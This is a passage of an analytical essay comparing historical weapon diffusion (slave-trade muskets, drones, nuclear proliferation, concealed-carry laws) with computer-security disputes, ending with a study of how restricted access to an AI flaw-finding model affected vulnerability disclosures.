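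Over the same period the export of enslaved people grew rapidly. The historians Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described the connection in 1974 as an arms race of "raid or be raided". A state without muskets was in danger from neighbours that had them. To buy muskets it had to export something, and Europeans most wanted people. The table illustrates this trap with invented numbers that rank the outcomes for one state's rulers, with 4 the best.

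| | Neighbour stays out of the trade | Neighbour sells captives for guns |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out of the trade** | 3 | 0 |
| **Sell captives for guns** | 4 | 1 |

The rulers do better by selling captives for guns, whatever the neighbour does. But if both states sell, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had stayed out of the trade. The table doesn't include outcomes for the captives, who had no say in the choice.

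Many historians find this story too simple. Philip Curtin argued that African kings fought political wars for their own reasons and sold prisoners as a by-product. A king of Asante, in what is now Ghana, said he did not make war to catch slaves "like a thief", but that if he killed an insolent king he was entitled to that king's gold, slaves and people. John Thornton thought African rulers wanted more guns because they were building larger armies, and that the supply of European weapons had not provoked more war. Guns could also protect people, especially behind walls, and hunters used them.

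The economist Warren Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, used annual British figures for 1699–1807 to try to determine whether guns helped raiders capture people or merely followed from political wars. He tracked gunpowder instead of guns because it was a more uniform product and spoiled in the damp, so each year's shipments were a fair guide to how much shooting people could do. If guns helped raiders, extra gunpowder should have led to extra slave exports after a delay, because raiding and marching captives to the coast took time; if guns merely followed from wars, it should not have.

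He found effects in both directions, which together form a cycle. When gunpowder imports were higher than usual relative to the slave trade, slave exports rose the following year. When slave exports rose, gunpowder imports grew for another two or three years. The effect of gunpowder on slave exports was statistically clear only after he adjusted for the presence of other European traders, who bought some of the people captured with British powder.

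Any popular import might have given the same result, since slave exporters were also the main importers. Whatley repeated the calculation with 17 other categories of goods instead of gunpowder. Most showed no clear effect. Wrought iron showed one, which supports his argument because that category probably included guns. But so did glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one class of textiles, and chance alone would probably not produce that many. He got a similar estimate for gunpowder by using the ends of European wars, when British makers had spare capacity and sold it cheaply to Africa. But peace also made it easier for slave ships to sail, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of gunpowder.

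Whatley's estimate implies that 1% more gunpowder went with an average of about 0.5% more slave exports over five years. He writes that the increase was 50%, but he measured both gunpowder and exports in logarithms, so his figure of 0.5 means half a per cent. On this reading, doubling the gunpowder would have raised exports by about 41%, which is still a very large effect in a trade that carried more than 13 million people from Africa.

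The figures combine the whole British trade along thousands of kilometres of coast, so they can't show why any particular ruler bought guns. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that the weapons only followed wars that would have happened anyway. Fear of being raided is still the most convincing explanation for why the cycle spread, though the evidence for it comes from historians' studies of particular places, not from these statistics.

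Access to firearms also left West African rulers dependent on people overseas, who decided whether they would get more. Blacksmiths in West Africa repaired firearms, but there is no evidence that anyone there manufactured them in the eighteenth century, so rulers had to keep buying. Britons sent 47 million pounds of gunpowder to Africa in the second half of the century, according to the Economic History Society's *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*. When Parliament banned private exports of gunpowder in 1756, at the start of the Seven Years' War, British merchants protested that they could not trade in Africa without it, and the government granted them exemptions.

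Equal access therefore didn't end the danger in the way the argument for distribution predicts. Two neighbours with the same muskets might deter each other, but each had to keep trading captives for muskets, and the captives were often people whom this deterrence didn't protect. For other technologies, too, it matters what late adopters must give up to catch up, who supplies them, and whether the race ends.

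### Drones, and armies that need fewer people

A small drone built from commercial parts costs far less than a combat aircraft, so by price alone it belongs with the hand grenade on Orwell's list of democratic weapons. Armed drones are among the newest weapons in Hariri and Wingender's data, which run to 2023, when governments were still in the early stages of adopting them. The data cover only drones in government service, so they can't show whether cheap ones help rebels.

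The older cases suggest that rebels who improvise a weapon before the army takes it seriously may gain an advantage. But that advantage may be short, because an army can choose one design, order it in bulk and train everyone to use it, as Russia did with its rifles. If the parts come from abroad, a government may be able to buy them more easily than its opponents can, or stop them at the border. And if the government learns to jam drones' radio links, drones no longer meet Orwell's condition that there be no answer to the weapon.

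A weapon's price may matter less to the spread of political power than the number of people needed to use it. Onorato and colleagues associate the end of the mass army with long-range precision weapons, which let a few specialists do what once took many soldiers. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that precise American weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army quickly across Europe. Hariri and Wingender report that, at a given level of military spending, states with better weapons tend to have fewer soldiers.

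Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human operator, would take this further. Suppose a rebel group has $1 million a month and a government has $50 million. Each has 1,000 trusted operators, and each operator can fly ten drones a month. Drones cost both sides the same, and each can be used only once.

| | Rebels' drones per month | Government's drones per month | Government's advantage |
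|---|---|---|---|
| Operators needed, $500 each | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Operators needed, $250 each | 4,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Operators needed, $100 each | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| No operators needed, $500 each | 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 to 1 |
| No operators needed, $100 each | 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 to 1 |

When drones need operators, the government runs out of trusted people before it runs out of money, so a falling price helps the rebels catch up. If the drones are autonomous, the government can use as many as it can afford. A falling price then increases both sides' forces by the same proportion, and the government's advantage stays at 50 to 1, the ratio of their budgets. Autonomous drones could therefore be as cheap as Orwell wished and still favour the richer side.

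In this invented example, the government has more money and both sides have the same number of willing operators. A rebel group with a rich foreign backer and few volunteers would instead gain from autonomy. But a popular movement usually has more supporters than money, and autonomy would make those supporters matter less. Autonomy would also weaken the bargaining power that Andreski described, because a ruler who doesn't need soldiers' cooperation has less reason to grant rights in exchange for it.

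The table measures the force each side could bring to a contest for control of a country. A person or small group that wants only to kill people doesn't need to win that contest, so a cheap weapon that works without accomplices is useful to them even if the government has fifty times as many.

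## Does arming more holders keep the peace? Nuclear weapons and private guns

Even an attacker who wants only to kill may hold back for fear that the victims or their protectors would retaliate. Two well-known arguments rely on this fear, one that more nuclear states would mean fewer wars and the other that more citizens carrying handguns would mean less crime.

### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

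The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that more nuclear states could make the world safer. Six or seven states had nuclear weapons at the time, and most people thought that each new nuclear state would make the world more dangerous. Waltz began by distinguishing defence, which persuades an attacker that he would fail, from deterrence, which persuades him that he would suffer for attacking even if he succeeded. Nuclear weapons, as Jervis had pointed out, protect a state by deterrence.

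Because the punishment is so large, even a small chance of it is enough. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the victim does not retaliate and loses *L* if it does, and the chance of retaliation is *r*. Attacking pays on average only if (1 − *r*)*G* is greater than *rL*, which means

*r* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the possible loss equals the gain, the attacker should go ahead whenever the chance of retaliation is below 50%. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a 0.1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter him.

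A weak country can therefore deter a strong one. It needs only enough weapons to make an enemy doubt that a surprise attack would destroy them all, and Waltz suggested that ten real weapons and ten dummies might be enough. A country with such a force has no reason to match a rival's extra missiles or to conquer territory as a buffer. Leaders are also less likely to start a war by misjudging who would win, as governments did in 1914, because the damage a few warheads would do to a capital is obvious.

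Many people feared that some new nuclear states would have reckless rulers. Waltz replied that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the usual examples, both became cautious when foreign powers threatened their rule. He thought deterrence required only that rulers be averse to catastrophic risks, even if they were irrational in other ways.

His conclusion doesn't extend to arming everyone. He thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than no spread, and better than rapid spread because states need time to learn what the weapons allow. He had in mind perhaps ten to eighteen nuclear governments, all with cities to lose. He also accepted that a minor power might one day use its weapons, but was reassured that the damage would probably stay within its region.

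### Sagan's reply

The political scientist Scott Sagan became Waltz's best-known opponent. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title, Waltz argued that "more may be better" and Sagan that "more will be worse". Sagan's central objection is that military and civilian organisations control nuclear weapons, and their habits and interests can make deterrence fail even when the country's leaders want to avoid war. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) looked for such failures in India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

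A state may attack a rival that is about to get the bomb, before deterrence can take hold. Sagan expects military officers to favour such attacks more than civilians do, because officers tend to think war is inevitable and prefer to choose its timing. In 1954 the head of the US Air Force recommended attacking the Soviet Union, but President Eisenhower refused. In late 1986 India's army began an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. According to one of his associates, the army chief hoped to provoke a response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. Another general wrote in his memoirs that the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, did not know of the plan. Gandhi did consider an attack during the crisis, but his civilian advisers talked him out of it.

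A deterrent also has to survive an enemy's first strike. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, as Waltz argued, but the routines of the organisations that handle them can give their location away. American analysts found Soviet missile silos partly by the wide bends in the roads leading to them, which crews had built for trucks carrying long missiles. Pakistani engineers later built the same kind of roads outside the garages where the army hid its missiles.

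Accidents are even harder to rule out. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a technician put a training tape into an American warning system, and its operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. In January 2001, an Indian factory manager touched the start button of a conventional missile while showing it to the defence secretary. The missile launched and killed another official. Sagan also noted that American screening each year removed 2.5–5% of the people previously cleared for nuclear duties, while India and Pakistan had no such programme.

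None of these incidents led to nuclear war, so an optimist can count them as evidence that the safeguards work. But Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. If each nuclear state had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year (an invented figure) of causing a nuclear war by accident, nine states would have about a 51% chance of causing at least one in 80 years, and forty states about 96%. Anyone who favours having forty nuclear states would have to show that the added weapons prevented enough other wars to outweigh the added risk.

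### India and Pakistan from Kargil to 2025

In May 1999, a year after the nuclear tests, India discovered Pakistani soldiers in mountain positions near Kargil, on its side of the line that divides Kashmir. The two armies fought for nearly two months, and over 1,000 soldiers died. Sagan argues that Pakistan's officers thought the nuclear balance let them take territory in Kashmir with impunity. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, in which smaller fights look safe because both states feel sure that neither will start a nuclear war.

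Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, instead finds nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation of why the Kargil war stayed small. India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, although it was preparing tanks for an attack elsewhere. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that nuclear weapons influenced Pakistan's decision. It also reports Panda and Narang's opposing view that the weapons emboldened Pakistan for a time but did not improve its results.

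The two countries have avoided all-out war since, but India has struck deeper in each major crisis in which it used force. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, Indian jets bombed a site in Pakistan beyond Kashmir. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at a Kashmiri resort, India fired missiles at targets that included sites in Pakistan's most populous province. Each side then attacked the other's air bases, and the fighting stopped on the fourth day. In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park considers the conflicts of 2025 more generally and concludes that nuclear weapons now encourage states to use limited conventional force. Deterrence has limited the violence between India and Pakistan, but both governments keep testing how far they can go, and a miscalculation could be catastrophic.

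### What the statistics show

A comparison of all countries over many years has to account for the fact that states in dangerous neighbourhoods are the ones that want the bomb, so nuclear states may fight more often for reasons unrelated to their weapons. To address this, Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, worked from a prediction of which states would acquire the weapons, as Hariri and Wingender later did. They found that the weapons raised a state's diplomatic status but had little effect on whether it fought. Fox and colleagues reran the diplomatic result in 2020 with Gartzke and Jo's data and code and got the same number, which confirms the calculation but not the assumptions behind it.

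Earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely than other pairs of states to fight a war. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant difference in either wars or smaller clashes.

Both results reflect how few cases there are. Suppose a typical pair of rivals goes to war once in 200 years, and researchers have a total of 100 years of data across all pairs of nuclear rivals. Even if nuclear weapons made no difference, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no war. A statistical model could then put the chance of war between nuclear rivals near zero, and a single war like Kargil would overturn that estimate. With so few cases, finding no significant difference does not show that the weapons have no effect.

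Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict than usual between two states when only one had nuclear weapons, apparently because states broaden their interests once they have the bomb. A reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found that this result depended on including every pair of states and pooling very different pairs. Other methods showed a robust deterrent effect but no robust emboldening effect.

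The evidence for the stability-instability paradox is stronger. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compares pairs of nuclear-armed states and finds that a shift from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one is associated with a 950% rise in the chance of a militarised dispute. If an unstable pair had a 2% chance of a dispute in a given year, a stable pair would have about a 21% chance. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, include indirect conflicts and find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to have them. So nuclear weapons may change how states fight more than whether they fight, and some of the harm falls on people in other countries.

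Trying to get nuclear weapons is dangerous too. Sobek, Foster and Robison find that the closer a state gets to having nuclear weapons, the more likely others are to attack it. The risk drops once it has them, though not below the risk for states that never tried. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

### The treaty that kept the number small

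Most governments chose to limit the number of holders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

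In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty.

The treaty isn't the only reason for this restraint. Waltz pointed out that by one count more than forty countries could already have built nuclear weapons around 1980, and most had chosen not to. Many felt safe enough without them, and others, such as South Korea, relied on an American promise of protection. But countries trust their neighbours not to build a bomb partly because of inspections, so the treaty's effect is hard to separate from countries' sense of safety.

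The price was a permanent inequality. The five recognised powers still have their weapons more than half a century later, though the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. States without the bomb depend on the promises of those that have it. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. (Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it.)

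AI would also be harder to restrict in the same way, because inspectors can weigh the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, but not the copies of a downloaded model.

### More guns, less crime?

From the 1980s, many American states widened access to concealed handguns by passing right-to-carry laws. Under these laws, officials must issue a concealed-handgun permit to any adult who meets fixed requirements. Supporters argue that if robbers can't tell who is armed, everyone becomes a riskier target, including people who don't carry a gun.

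The economists John Lott and David Mustard (1997) tested this idea in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*. Using county data for 1977–1992, they estimated that right-to-carry laws reduced murder by about 8%, rape by 5% and aggravated assault by 7%. Property crime rose, which they attributed to criminals switching to thefts that avoided contact with the victim. They calculated that if the remaining states had passed such laws, there would have been about 1,570 fewer murders in 1992. Lott later expanded the study into a book, *More Guns, Less Crime*.

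To measure a law's effect, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. In the late 1980s crack cocaine drove up violence in large cities, many of them in states without right-to-carry laws. States that passed the laws would have looked safer by comparison even if the laws had done nothing. In *Firearms and Violence* (2004), a National Research Council committee reanalysed the data and found that the estimates changed with the years and other factors included. It concluded that the evidence could not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. One member, James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the finding that the laws reduced murders held up.

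John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber (2019) used a newer method in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*. They compared each state that passed a right-to-carry law with a "synthetic" state, a weighted average of states without one. For example, 60% of one state's crime rate plus 40% of another's might closely follow the adopting state's rate for years before the law. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Across 33 states, violent crime ten years after adoption was 13–15% higher than in the synthetic states. These estimates can be wrong if something else that affects crime changed at the same time, and Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell disputed them.

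Permit holders need not commit these extra crimes themselves. In a study of 47 large cities, Donohue and colleagues (2022) estimated that gun thefts rose by about 35% after states passed the laws, though with considerable uncertainty, and that the police solved 13% fewer violent crimes. People who carry guns sometimes leave them in cars, where thieves can steal them, so laws meant for honest citizens can also arm criminals.

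The 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, RAND's review of the research, gave its strongest rating, "supportive evidence", to the finding that right-to-carry laws increase firearm homicides. Lott and some other researchers still reject that conclusion. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but the evidence now leans against the claim that more people carrying guns means less violent crime. The question will become harder to settle because the Supreme Court struck down the remaining states' discretionary permit rules in 2022, leaving few states for comparison.

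### Would deterrence stop an anonymous attacker?

Four conditions help nuclear deterrence work: few actors hold the weapons, victims can usually tell who attacked, the means of retaliation survive the attack, and the attacker has something to lose. Conditions are very different when the attacker is an anonymous person with a capable AI model.

Nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs, and each government can study all the others closely. A million people with a dangerous tool would form about 500 billion pairs. An attack is also easier to trace when few states could have launched it. Waltz argued that no state could be sure of hiding its responsibility for a secret nuclear attack, and that a nuclear-armed Libya would even have to fear punishment for an attack by someone else. This fear makes each state careful, but it depends on a short list of suspects, because nobody can retaliate on a guess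 when there are a million.

For an individual, *r* in the earlier formula is the chance that the authorities identify and punish the attacker. Suppose a thief expects to steal $50,000 and would put the cost of a prison sentence at $1 million. A chance of punishment above about 5% will deter the thief. A thief who hides well enough to cut that chance to 1% will go ahead. Identification is more likely with a closed model, because its developer can keep records of who asked for what.

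The means of retaliation would survive, because one person can hardly destroy a country's police and courts. But the attacker's tool would survive too. Weapons that an enemy can't destroy are reassuring between nuclear states because they remove the temptation to strike first, but an individual who keeps copies of an AI model in several places makes it harder for the police to disarm him.

Most people, including most professional criminals, have something to lose. Waltz wrote that rulers want a country that they can continue to rule, but the few people Bostrom worries about may want nothing of the kind. If *L* is zero, even near-certain punishment does not deter them. It also does not stop people from causing harm by accident, and Sagan's examples show that even careful, highly trained organisations have accidents.

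### A gun does not repair its target

A handgun protects its owner by threatening or injuring an attacker, but it can't block a bullet. The cases of nuclear weapons and private guns are therefore both about deterrence, and they are poor guides to tools that can protect people without threatening anyone.

A tool that finds software flaws can provide defence in Waltz's sense, which needs none of the conditions that deterrence needs. If a maintainer uses the tool to fix a flaw, an attack through that flaw fails, even if nobody can identify the attacker and he doesn't care about punishment. One repair can also protect everyone who installs it, whereas an armed citizen can protect only the people nearby. The gun comparison fits better where AI helps people attack something that nobody can repair in time, because giving the victims the same AI would not protect them.

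## In computer security, has wide access helped attackers or defenders?

Computer security ought to be a favourable case for wide access, because defenders can fix the flaws that attackers exploit. Since the 1970s, governments, companies and researchers have fought over whether the public should have strong encryption, the details of software flaws and the source code of important programs. Supporters of wide access largely won all three disputes.

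### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments did most of the serious work on it until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key even when others are listening. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996.

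Officials made an argument about encryption much like today's case against open weights. They accepted that most users were honest, but argued that criminals and terrorists would use encryption too and that nobody could recall a published program. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two government agencies held copies of the keys. The researcher Matt Blaze showed a year later that users could defeat the part of the chip that gave the agencies access, and few people wanted the chip anyway. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its export rules.

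Encryption now protects card payments, medical records and most web traffic. It heavily favours the defender, because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the user. A machine that tries a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to go through every 40-bit key, the longest that American companies could readily export for much of the 1990s. For a 128-bit key it needs about ten thousand billion billion years. When both sides get faster computers, the defender can add a few more bits and widen the advantage.

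The export rules also did lasting damage. To sell abroad, companies built weak encryption modes into their software, and many web servers still supported them long after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use the weak modes. Still, the officials were right that criminals would use encryption. Police come across phones they can't read, and ransomware uses encryption to lock victims' files until they pay.

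The encryption case is a limited precedent for AI because encryption is mostly defensive. Like one of Jervis's forts, it protects its owner without helping him attack anyone else, whereas a model that finds security flaws gives him a way to break into other people's computers.

### Publishing flaws

The details of a flaw help both those who want to repair it and those who want to exploit it, so the dispute over publishing them is a closer match. In the 1990s many researchers posted full details on public mailing lists because companies tended to ignore private reports. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called this "information anarchy" and blamed it for a series of damaging worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. Supporters of publication replied that attackers would find the flaws anyway and that companies repaired only the flaws that embarrassed them.

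Both sides were partly right. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that vendors were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to study zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before anyone discloses them. The few attackers who knew of a flaw had exploited it for an average of 312 days before disclosure, usually against few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose, in some cases 100,000-fold.

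The industry settled on a compromise in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and the maker gets a set period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before the details become public. This gives defenders a temporary head start.

Repairing a flaw helps more if attackers would otherwise have found it. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of about 200 secret flaws and ways of exploiting them. They estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of such a collection each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly figure at 15–20% for several widely used programs. At either rate, nobody else would have found most of the repaired flaws within a year.

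AI may be raising these rates. The 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools identified a flaw that a different researcher then found independently. The developers now plan to release repairs more often instead of saving them up. As Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out, such overlap favours the defender, but only if the repair comes quickly.

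### Many eyes

Anyone can read and change the source code of open-source software. Eric Raymond summed up the case for it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The companies behind the July 2026 letter made much the same claim about open AI models.

The best-known test came in 2014 with the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypted a large share of the world's web traffic. The flaw, introduced in a version released in March 2012, let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and keys. Anyone could have inspected the faulty code, yet two years passed before a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the mistake. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Thousands of companies relied on the code, and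 each could assume that someone else was checking it, as Hirshleifer's work on best-shot protection would suggest.

Websites then had to install the repair. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly to see which sites had done so (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). The 100 most popular sites were all safe within 48 hours. Among the encrypted sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. The researchers found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within a day of it.

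The second test involved a deliberate attack. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a machine he was using for other work took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a small compression tool found on most Linux systems, and found that someone had added a backdoor, or secret entrance. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work for the project, while other accounts, probably false, pressed its unpaid maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions and used it to add the backdoor.

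Openness let the attacker into xz, and it also let Freund trace the problem through somebody else's code and warn everyone before the malicious version had reached most stable systems. But he wasn't reviewing xz when he found the backdoor, and he might never have looked if the malicious code had run slightly faster. Closed software may be no safer, because its flaws are harder for outsiders to count. Heartbleed and xz show that a program can go almost unread even when many people are allowed to look at it. AI could change that, since a model can read code that volunteers don't get round to.

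### Skills and costs

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that sweeping claims about whether computer networks favour attack are misguided. She compares what an operation is worth to the attacker, minus its cost, with the same figure for the defender. Both figures depend on the organisations involved, above all on how well they create and manage complicated technology. In her view, attackers have done well mainly because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers usually have a simpler goal, such as a thief finding one way in, than defenders, who have to keep a whole organisation running safely.

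Attacks become expensive when the goal is precise. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than defence cost Iran. But both sides probably valued success at about a hundred times what they spent, so the cost ratio is unlikely to have determined what either side did.

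If she is right, a tool that finds software flaws will help a hospital whose team installs fixes overnight much more than one with a part-time technician, and it will make both easier to attack.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

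Anthropic limited access to the model to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic said it wanted to let defenders work before similar models spread to people who would misuse them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

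This was a deliberate head start. Software makers and researchers register most disclosed flaws in a shared public international catalogue, so anyone can check what changed. In November, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London published *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which analysed about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026.

### What happened at the chosen firms

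A simple count of disclosures would mislead, because public AI tools were also improving and everyone was finding more flaws. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM) with firms that did not have the model. For example, if disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms and rose by half elsewhere, he would credit the model with a doubling.

His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join at any stage. They did have Chinese models, but the best, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4 on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview and about 40 for the strongest public American models. He also checked against 26 large non-Chinese firms, but only until May, since some may have joined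 in June.

| | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40% |
| Share exploited within a month | down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) | down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published (zero-days) | down about 70%, from 1.2% | down about 60%, from 1.4% |

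Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures more than doubled, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times, so the model was not finding only minor ones. The median wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. A test using a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect, as it should if the method works.

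The 40% in the right-hand column deserves more attention than the headline figure usually gets. It is less certain statistically and covers only the first two months, before disclosures peaked. But large Western firms with public AI models are arguably a better guide than Chinese router makers to what Mythos Preview added. Chinese firms also work under different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects changed around the launch.

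Some of the increase came from outside the firms. The number of flaws that the average Glasswing firm credited its own staff with finding rose from about 4 a month to 32, but staff finds account for only a third to two fifths of the extra disclosures. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Those people had no access to Mythos Preview, though they may have had better public tools or simply more interest in the work.

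Established outside researchers shifted from the Glasswing firms' software to other companies' software. Many of them earn money from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, and they now had to compete with the companies' own AI. Compared with a researcher who had never worked on the Glasswing firms' software, one who had previously worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. If the pattern is real, firms without the model gained a little, because people who used to search Microsoft's code began searching theirs. The shift may partly continue a drift that began in 2025, and the numbers are small. For the researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the drop amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years.

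### Fewer attacks, or more harmless flaws?

The fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited does not necessarily mean that they exploited fewer. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them within a month, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to about 0.6%, but the victims of those 14 are no better off.

Something like this seems to have happened. Neither the number of exploited flaws nor the number of zero-days changed significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". His counts can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. He found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, which gives some reassurance about the old fear that disclosure arms attackers.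 The new flaws were as dangerous as earlier ones by standard risk scores, and working demonstrations of how to exploit them appeared about as often, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers may have had more openings than they had time to use, a limit that AI could relax.

The benefit may also come later. Attackers probably prepared most of the zero-days of summer 2026 before April, and the 13 firms together have only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year. But attackers still find some flaws before defenders do. Suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware's server-management software from early September, more than two months before a fix was available, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). VMware's owner, Broadcom, had been a Glasswing partner from the start.

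Mosk could see when companies released repairs but not when customers installed them. The companies kept pace with the extra work. For flaws reported through one independent programme, he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, and the main Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to release repairs. But these figures leave out the many flaws still waiting for a repair.

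In the study, selected firms had access to Mythos Preview while attackers, as far as anyone knows, had nothing as good. This is like improving only the defender's tools in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws. We can therefore learn little from the study about what would happen if everyone had Mythos Preview.

### Thousands of findings and 217 repairs

In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mosk estimates that the 13 firms disclosed only about 470 extra flaws a month. The bottleneck, according to the update, is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that AI finds.

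The shortage of labour is worst in open-source software. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Independent firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 findings that looked serious and confirmed about 91% of them. But a volunteer has to understand each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

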